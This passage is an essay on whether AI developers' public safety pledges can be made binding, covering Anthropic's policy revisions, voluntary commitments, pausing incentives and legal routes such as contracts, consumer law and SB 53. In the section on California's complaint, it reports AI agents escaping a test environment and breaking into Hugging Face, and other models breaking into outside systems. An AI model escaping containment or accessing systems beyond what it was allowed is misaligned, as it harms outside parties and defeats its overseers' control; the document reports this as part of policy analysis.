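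On March 31, 2025, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the tests for each level in advance. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives as the reason that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". On May 22, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards. When Obsolete asked about the missing definition of ASL-4, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". The company later pointed out that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests meant to show that a model was getting close.

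Anthropic broke no rule in force when it released the model, because it had amended the relevant rule 52 days earlier. On May 14, it had also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risks in question. Both changes drew far less attention than an open breach would have.

The policy still had some force for commitments whose burden Anthropic could bear. The company applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without being sure that the model needed them, and built filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also admits that under the first version of the policy it completed one set of evaluations three days late and left some standard techniques out of others.

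The larger retreat came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some safeguards needed at higher levels, such as protecting weights against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose. Instead, it chose goals it described as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

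The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that many readers had taken the policy as a promise to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI judged it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow, though it worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse. GovAI's judgment seems right to a point, because outsiders who know that a promise is only a goal can at least plan accordingly.

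Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since, making nine versions in under three years. Some of the changes strengthened it. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of its directors, power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But in July it cut the guaranteed readership of the unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic has also acted on its nonbinding goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on October 6, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, though Anthropic both set this goal and judged that it had been met.

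### How other voluntary commitments have fared

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

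The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, had the six highest scores. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on this measure, including Meta and Nvidia, which have since signed the White House Accord.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept a commitment; the company may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights. Some signatories barely develop models. The high scores need similar caution, since OpenAI might have done the same things without a pledge. The firmest finding by Wang and colleagues is a design flaw in the commitments,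 which gave nobody the job of checking compliance. In the inequality, p was therefore close to zero, and a company's reputation could depend only on what it chose to reveal.

The commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 were stricter as written. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 16 original signatories and four later ones. Each company agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish a safety framework. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

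Many signatories did not publish a framework, which was the easy part of the pledge. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, reported in February 2025 that most of the original 16 had fallen short on some component (The Midas Project, 2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that by November of that year, eight of the 20 signatories still had no published framework, including all three Chinese signatories.

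It is hard to hold companies to the frameworks they did publish. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from older safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers thought natural for a young field. They objected more to the wording, which was often too vague to show whether a company had kept its commitments. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposed that outsiders check each company against its own framework. Anthropic has promised such a review about once a year, covering only whether the company followed its procedures.

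We can't tell from this whether a company would cancel a model under the Seoul commitments. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them, so even a clear refusal to comply could look like a judgement call.

### Rules written too early

Developers can reasonably argue that pledges should stay revocable because people who write safety rules for future AI systems will get some of them wrong. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were mostly chat programs. The policy required new tests every three months, but the company found that this pushed its teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing, so it changed the interval to six months. It also supported a laboratory trial to determine how much its models could help with biological weapons, but the trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the results came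 in. A developer bound forever to its 2023 rules would waste effort on some risks and miss others.

Yet this argument supports allowing changes, not letting the developer make them alone and at once. Kydland and Prescott accepted that rules sometimes need changing, and suggested that a legislature could write economic rules that take effect only after two years, so that nobody could rewrite them to suit the needs of the moment. Susanne Lohmann (1992) studied a related arrangement in which a government can override its central bank but faces a penalty for doing so. The government will then tolerate small inconveniences and use the override only for serious mistakes.

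A developer could promise 90 days' notice before it loosens any safety rule, with an exception for emergencies if an outside body agrees. Under such a clause, the promise about ASL-4 would still have been in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, and Anthropic would have had to keep it, delay the model, ask for an exception or break its word openly. The clause would only have delayed the February 2026 rewrite until late May, unless someone outside the company had the power to refuse it.

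### Rivals who don't stop

The other strong defence of revocable pledges is about competition. Anthropic argues in its current policy that if one developer stops and the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

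The difficulty appears in a simple game where two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. In each cell below, the first number is the developer's payoff and the second is its rival's. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Developer races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the developer promises to slow down whatever the rival does, the rival gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing, so it races and the developer gets 0. If the developer instead promises to slow down only when the rival does, the rival gets 3 by slowing and 1 by racing, so it slows, and both are better off than if they had raced. But once the rival has slowed, the developer could gain 1 by breaking its promise, the same amount it could gain by breaking the unconditional promise while the rival raced. The condition *pL + R ≥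 B* therefore still applies, with the same B. The developer must also be able to see what the rival is doing.

The case against acting alone is probably weaker than the game suggests. Fixing a model that has been breaking into other companies' computers makes people safer whatever the developer's rivals do. Good practices can also spread. Amodei says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then tend to take more interest in it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the company's October share filing as a sign that it would not slow down alone. A month later, Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks with no matching promise from a rival. But a company with billions in the bank can withstand a six-week delay, and it might not withstand an open-ended halt.

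Anthropic's policy already contains some conditional pledges. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all its competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does. It also pledges to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is markedly better and costs no more to adopt, but does not promise to delay until it has done so.

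These terms do not cover a close race in which even one competitor is careless, which is about the most dangerous situation and may be the most likely. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the pledges do not cover. It also decides for itself whether it is ahead and how careful the others are, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure. A rival could hardly rely on such a promise when deciding how far to hold back.

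Many of the people who build these systems want someone else to provide that assurance. In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wrote that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control its pace. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

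The letter's signatories call for the means to slow down later, but the letter commits nobody to doing so. That helped it attract signatures from people who disagree about whether a slowdown is needed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the wording hid how bad the danger was. For credibility, the number of signatures matters less than the signatories' admission that they doubt their own employers can hold back alone.

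On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed a more specific plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. OpenAI argued that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported OpenAI's complaint that it now makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

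OpenAI suggested *perplexity* as a measure, alongside other tests. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, and perplexity measures how well it predicted the pieces that came next. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would score lower. In an agreement between competitors, a single number leaves less to argue about than a phrase like "strong evidence". But the scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and method, and none of the models has trained on that text. Perplexity is also a poor measure of what a model can do with tools and more time to work.

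Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. If rivals kept to a shared limit, each developer would have less to fear from stopping. But without specified checks or penalties, p and L would both be zero, and a company that believed its rivals were cheating would have an excuse to cheat too. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

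International treaties offer a model for firmer conditional pledges. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases would bind its members only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United Nations kept the count, so no country could decide for itself that the others had done too little. Russia's ratification met the condition, and the treaty took effect in February 2005.

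A developer could write the example pledge in the same way: "Our council's power to stop our models takes effect when three other leading developers have granted the same power, as certified by an evaluator that we all accept." This would answer the complaint about stopping alone, and outsiders could see how many developers still had to join. But the pledge might never take effect, like OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival. Requiring three others instead of all would prevent a single holdout from blocking the arrangement, but the developers that joined would have to accept losing some ground to the holdout.

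## Whether a public promise can be enforced in court

Suppose a developer posts on its website, "We will give an independent safety council the power to stop our models," but signs nothing. A year later the council orders a halt and the developer carries on. Anyone who sued would have to show that the law gives them, in particular, a claim against the developer, and then ask for a remedy that a judge can grant. American law matters most here because most leading developers are American, though the details vary by state.

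### The pledge as a contract

A contract needs an offer that someone accepts, terms definite enough for a court to apply, and *consideration*, which means each side gives or promises something in exchange.

A statement to the public can be a contractual offer. In the 1890s the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised a £100 reward to anyone who caught influenza after using its inhaler as directed, and said it had put £1,000 in a bank to show it was serious. Louisa Carlill used the inhaler, fell ill and won the money in England's Court of Appeal. The advertisement had told readers what to do and what they would get in return. The example pledge doesn't ask anyone to do anything, so the public gives nothing in exchange, and a judge would probably read it as an announcement of company policy. The judge also couldn't tell from the pledge who sits on the council, when it may act, or how quickly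 a model must stop.

Redrafting can fix all of this. The council would first become a legal entity, such as a nonprofit corporation, so that it could hold rights and sue. It would then sign an agreement with the developer. The council would promise to review models and keep the developer's secrets, and the developer would promise to halt within a stated time when the council orders it to. Even detailed negotiations usually bind nobody until both sides sign. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies' deal reached the contracts stage and then collapsed.

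Someone without a contract may still have a claim under *promissory estoppel*, which lets a court enforce a clear promise if that person reasonably relied on it and lost something as a result. The best claimant might be an employee, such as a researcher who turned down a better-paid job because of the example pledge. But the court can limit the remedy to what fairness requires, and the researcher would be more likely to get the lost pay than an order halting a model.

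Courts are also reluctant to treat corporate reassurances as promises. General Motors obtained tax breaks from Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, for its Willow Run plant, and told the township that its investment would allow continuous employment there if demand was favourable. When the company decided to move the work to Texas, a judge ordered it to keep production at Willow Run. The Michigan Court of Appeals reversed the order in 1993, reasoning that companies seeking tax breaks routinely make such statements and that the township should not have relied on them. The example pledge is firmer because "we will give" is unconditional. To remove the doubt, a developer could add, "Our employees and customers may rely on this commitment."

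If the council has a contract but is too timid to enforce it, other people may want to. The law generally lets outsiders sue on a contract only if the signatories meant to give them that right. In *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), companies had taken federal money in exchange for a promise to hire unemployed residents of East Los Angeles, then failed to provide the jobs. California's Supreme Court would not let the residents sue, because the contracts provided for refunds to the government and gave the residents no claim of their own. A promise meant to protect all of humanity has the same problem on a larger scale. Naming the enforcers in the contract, for instance two nonprofits and a state attorney general, solves this. Commercial contracts often contain a clause that denies rights to everyone except the signatories.

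Even a successful claim may not stop the model. The normal remedy for breach of contract is money to cover the claimant's loss, and the council loses no money when a model keeps running. The parties could fix a sum in advance, say $20 million a day, but courts may refuse to enforce an amount that looks more like a punishment than an estimate of harm. The council needs *specific performance*, an order to do what the contract requires. Judges grant it when money would be a poor substitute, which is easy to argue here, but they dislike orders that require them to supervise a business day to day.

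A court can supervise an order not to do something more easily than an order to do it. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), an English court would not force the soprano Johanna Wagner to sing at the theatre that had engaged her, but it did forbid her to sing at a rival one. The council's lawyers should therefore prefer "the developer will not run a halted model without our written consent" to "the developer will cooperate with the council". They should also require the developer to stop first and argue afterward, since even an emergency order can take days.

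### The panel that would have judged AGI

OpenAI did once give an outside body a decision by contract. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end when AGI arrived, so the companies needed a way to tell whether it had. At first OpenAI's board was to decide, using a definition in the charter that was open to dispute. Willison traces a report that a 2023 agreement instead used a financial test, under which AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, the maximum its earliest investors could receive. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made (OpenAI, 2025).

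If the panel had verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft would have lost its revenue-sharing agreement with OpenAI and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran through 2030. OpenAI could not end these terms by declaring AGI on its own, because Microsoft could have sued to keep its rights until the panel agreed. OpenAI therefore gave up real control, but only over the decision about whether it had reached AGI. The panel had no power to stop a model, and it could not consider the question of AGI until OpenAI made a declaration.

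The arrangement lasted six months. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reported that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no duty to announce AGI. The motive seems to have been commercial. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft thought this might break their existing contract. OpenAI never declared AGI while the clause was in force, so the panel never had a declaration to verify.

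The contract bound OpenAI, which had to bargain with Microsoft to change it. But once the two companies agreed, nobody else had a right to object. A safety council could sign away its powers the same way, perhaps under pressure from a developer that funds it. A careful drafter would therefore also require the named outside enforcers to consent to any amendment.

### Laws against misleading statements

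Governments can act on a false statement even when there is no contract. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices. Only the FTC can sue under this section.

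If a developer says "Our safety council can stop any model" but its engineers ignore the council, it is making a false claim about the present. A promise about the future, such as "We will give a safety council the power", is deceptive if the developer never meant to keep it, or if the developer leaves it on its website after dropping the plan. But a sincere promise that the developer later abandons openly usually isn't deceptive, so deception law is a poor remedy for time inconsistency.

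The FTC has held technology companies to what they said about privacy. In 2012 Facebook accepted an order settling charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then shared it. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking that order and to set up an independent privacy committee on its board. A deception claim can therefore change how a company governs itself. But this took a second case, because a first violation of section 5 usually brings only an order, with heavy penalties if the company breaks it. The FTC might also struggle to show that a safety council matters to someone who bought a chatbot to write emails, though it might well matter to a hospital or a bank.

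States have similar laws. California's Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and the state's attorney general can use it without proving that anyone relied on a statement or lost money. In 2002 California's Supreme Court let an activist, Marc Kasky, sue Nike over its public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court treated Nike's press releases and letters as commercial speech, which has less legal protection than political argument, and Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. A developer's blog posts about its safety practices are similar to Nike's statements, so a court might treat them as commercial speech too.

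Kasky had lost nothing himself, and since 2004 a private plaintiff must have lost money or property to sue. Four nonprofits are now testing what counts as such a loss. On November 12, 2026, they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, claiming that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with harm from the companies' models, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants*. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss from a doctors' association in 2023. The nonprofits want a court order barring each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). None of the companies ever promised that, and the suit relies mainly on the companies' warnings about catastrophe, so it is a weak test of whether a pledge is enforceable.

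### Promises to shareholders

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its investors can sue as well. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule on securities fraud, they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that a reasonable investor would consider important, and that their shares lost value when the truth came out. But a company can owe damages even for an honest mistake in the documents for its initial public offering. A 1995 federal law protects predictions and plans that come with meaningful warnings, but not those made in an initial public offering.

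Companies often defend themselves by calling a statement *puffery*, meaning talk too vague for any reasonable investor to rely on. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a suit over Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics, which the company's chief executive had violated, because such codes express aspirations. A court would almost certainly treat "We take safety extremely seriously" as puffery too.

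Specific claims are riskier for a company. After an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in 2010, a federal judge let investors sue over the company's safety statements, which included published accident rates. The case settled for $265 million. If a developer tells investors that its council reviewed every model last year and can halt any of them within an hour, a court can check those claims, and the developer will have trouble defending them as puffery.

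A company's warnings to investors can help protect it from its shareholders, but others can use those warnings as evidence. Anthropic said in a filing on November 10 that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and the nonprofits quoted this in their complaint two days later.

The larger problem is that securities law compensates investors for losing money. If a developer ignores its council and launches ahead of its rivals, and its share price rises, its shareholders have no loss to sue over, however dangerous the launch is.

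### California's complaint against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, the company OpenAI Group PBC, and up to 100 defendants whom the state may identify later. The state makes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for *public nuisance*, an activity that harms a whole community. Section 3494 of the state's Civil Code lets public officials act to end a public nuisance.

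The state relies on OpenAI's assurances about how it develops and tests models. According to the complaint, OpenAI told customers and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in environments strong enough to keep them from breaking out and doing damage. It also told the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw experimental tests. The state alleges that OpenAI removed protections from experimental models and, for weeks, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It says that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face and "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

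These statements mostly describe what OpenAI was already doing, so a court can compare them with the company's logs and emails. OpenAI had not promised to hand control of its tests to anyone. If it had said that an outside council could halt the tests, the state could have asked whether anyone told the council that agents were loose.

The state also argues in its complaint that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks.

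California wants injunctions, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. But a court can count misleading communications instead of incidents. In a California case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the court counted hundreds of thousands of violations this way, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million. If a judge found that OpenAI had sent a misleading assurance to a million Californians and counted each one, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant, although judges can set a lower figure.

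The injunction could matter more than the money. The state's suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI has said it is already doing much of this. After the attack, it promised stronger controls on agents and "more isolated" test environments, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI can now relax those measures whenever it likes, but under an injunction it would need the judge's permission, and relaxing them without it would be contempt of court.

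OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the major developers have found. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The first point has some merit as a complaint about fairness, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have all had models break into outside systems, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own tests.

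A lawsuit may also reveal facts that a company would not volunteer. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively and will continue to do so. If the case goes forward, the state can ask the judge to order fuller disclosure, which would let outsiders check OpenAI's account of its own tests. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

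### Florida's request for a halt

Florida has asked a judge for something much closer to a transfer of control. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, over ChatGPT's effects on users, including children and a man accused of a mass shooting. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance. The suit seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

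On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. It would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model "without independent third-party guardrails and approval", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Such an order would give a third party a veto over development as well as release, which is more than any developer has offered. Uthmeier also asked for limits on how OpenAI treats minors and on what it says about the safety of ChatGPT.

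Uthmeier's brief quotes OpenAI's leaders in support of its request for an injunction. In passages reproduced in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, the brief calls the motion "a rare request for an injunction where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it" and says that "they have asked the government to tie them to the mast". The phrase refers to the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks.

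The comparison is imperfect because Altman had called for the whole industry to slow down. A developer can sensibly want every company bound and still object to being bound alone. Pusateri replied that OpenAI wanted policies that cover the entire industry, and added that the company had already paused training of its most capable models.

Florida must also show that it is likely to win the underlying case and that waiting would cause harm that money can't repair. A chatbot's effect on teenagers is only loosely connected to a halt on all unapproved model development. A Florida judge may hesitate to stop a California company's research everywhere, especially when the third party that would approve development hasn't been named yet. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI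 had resumed training on October 1, three days after Uthmeier filed the motion.

Uthmeier also invited Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. Altman did not take this up, but a developer that wanted to bind itself could agree to a court order. It would then have to ask the judge to change the order and give a good reason, whereas it can withdraw a promise on its website by editing the page. The developer could also negotiate the terms, including who the third party is and what counts as a new model. No AI developer has yet accepted such an order over the training of its models.

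### Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

A legislature can avoid many of these difficulties by penalising a developer for breaking its published safety policy. California did this in SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and comply with it. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well the company follows its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

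New York's RAISE Act follows a similar design. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it sets out a way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories agree to adopt a framework and to proceed with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

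| Law | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission can fine since August 2026 |

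The European maximum is in a different class. At the rate of its sales from July through September, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year, 3% of which is about $2 billion. That is more than the $1.5 billion that a six-week halt might cost the company on the lower estimate given earlier, though less than the $7.7 billion on the higher one. (The Commission would use the previous year's revenue, which for a company growing this fast would be smaller.)

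If a developer put the example pledge into its SB 53 framework, ignoring the council would break California law, and nobody would have to prove consideration, reliance or a loss. But the developer would still control the wording. In February 2026 the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only if such a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. A pledge that leaves "stop" undefined would be open to the same kind of dispute.

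SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law penalises breaking the framework in force, so a developer that foresees a conflict with its council can amend it first. Public notice would come after the change, too late for anyone to object.

Congress could also override state laws such as SB 53. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* notes that a presidential order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of differing state rules. The order itself can't repeal SB 53.

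### Whether liability makes companies promise less

If companies have to pay for breaking a public promise but not for declining to make one, their lawyers will advise them not to make promises. Some evidence supports this worry. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for that law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later it dropped the pledge to pause from the voluntary policy, though it gave other reasons.

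Still, how much is lost when liability deters a pledge depends on how likely the developer was to keep it. Suppose a public pledge earns a developer $20 million in goodwill and breaking it would cost $100 million in damages. A developer that sees a 5% chance of breaking the pledge expects to pay $5 million, so it makes the pledge. One that sees a 60% chance expects to pay $60 million, so it doesn't. Without liability, both would make the pledge, and outsiders couldn't tell them apart. Liability would therefore reduce the number of pledges but give people better reason to believe the ones that remained.

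The objection is stronger for disclosure. If admitting to late evaluations, as Anthropic did, could lead to a $1 million fine, companies would have good reason to stop making such admissions, and the public would know less. SB 53 partly addresses this by scaling penalties to the severity of the violation. A better rule would also penalize a lapse much less if the company promptly reports it than if the company hides it.

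SB 53 also requires every large developer to publish a framework, including its approach to outside assessments, so a company can't escape liability by having no policy. It can still write a weak one, because the law does not set a limit on acceptable risk or require anyone outside the company to have a veto. The threat of liability can make developers keep the promises they choose to make, but a legislature that wants a particular promise will have to require it.

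### Which routes could actually stop a model

| Route | Who can use it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Signed contract | Signatories and named enforcers | Money for a loss, or an order to perform |
| Promissory estoppel | People who relied on the promise | Usually money |
| FTC Act, section 5 | The FTC | An order, then penalties for breaking it |
| State unfair-competition law | State officials, or people who lost money or property | Injunction or refunds, plus penalties if the state sues |
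| Securities fraud law | Investors and the US securities regulator | Damages or penalties |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State attorneys general | Penalties |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Fines, or limits on sale in the EU |

Investors have the clearest route to damages for a false statement, because their losses are easy to measure and can be large. Consumers can recover some of what they paid. People whom a model has put at risk but not injured get nothing from either kind of case. They must wait until they are injured or rely on a public official to act for them.

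A signed contract is the most direct way to compel a developer to halt, because the judge would be enforcing what the developer agreed to do. An injunction under state law could impose similar duties, but the state must first prove a violation and then persuade the judge that a halt is the right response. The European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. Under the AI Act, it can also turn safety measures that a developer offers during an inquiry into binding commitments. A developer could offer the example pledge in this way, but the Commission's power over sales in Europe might not cover a model used only inside the developer's American offices.

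A version of the pledge written to be enforceable in court might read: "We have signed a contract with the Safety Council, a nonprofit corporation. If the council halts a model, we will not run it without the council's written consent, even while we dispute the halt. The council and two named organisations may each ask a court to enforce this contract, and we cannot amend it unless all three agree." A judge could enforce that if one of the three found out that the model was still running.

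## Writing the transfer into a company's charter or a trust

The contract at the end of the last example may give away more than the developer's board has the legal power to give, and the people who signed it can later agree to cancel it. Company law offers a way around both problems, because a corporation's founding document binds whoever runs the company. The aim is *entrenchment*, meaning rules that make an arrangement hard to amend or revoke.

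Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs what their boards may give away. Section 141(a) of the state's corporation law puts the board of directors in charge of a company's business, except where the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The certificate is the document a company files with the state to come into existence. Lawyers often call it the charter, but it is a different document from the 2018 OpenAI charter, which is a statement of principles.

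The rule protects investors. Directors owe the company and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care, and stockholders can sue directors who breach those duties. A safety council that made decisions in the board's place might owe stockholders no such duties. That would be intentional, since the council is meant to protect everyone else, but it is also why a Delaware judge might scrutinize the arrangement.

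### The Moelis case and the statute that followed

The leading case concerns an investment bank, Moelis & Company. In 2014, just before it sold shares to the public, the bank signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, that required his consent for 18 kinds of decision, including taking on large debts and hiring or firing senior executives. A pension fund that owned shares sued nine years later.

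In February 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down the founder's consent rights, holding that they limited the directors' judgement so heavily that they broke section 141(a). Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) explains that the court also recognised that the same terms would have been valid in the company's certificate of incorporation.

Many companies had similar agreements, and the legislature acted within months. Section 122(18), in force since August 2024, lets a corporation promise a current or prospective stockholder, by contract, that it will not do certain things, or will not do them without someone's consent. The stockholder must give something in return, but the board decides how much is enough. According to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*, the contract can include only terms that the certificate could lawfully contain.

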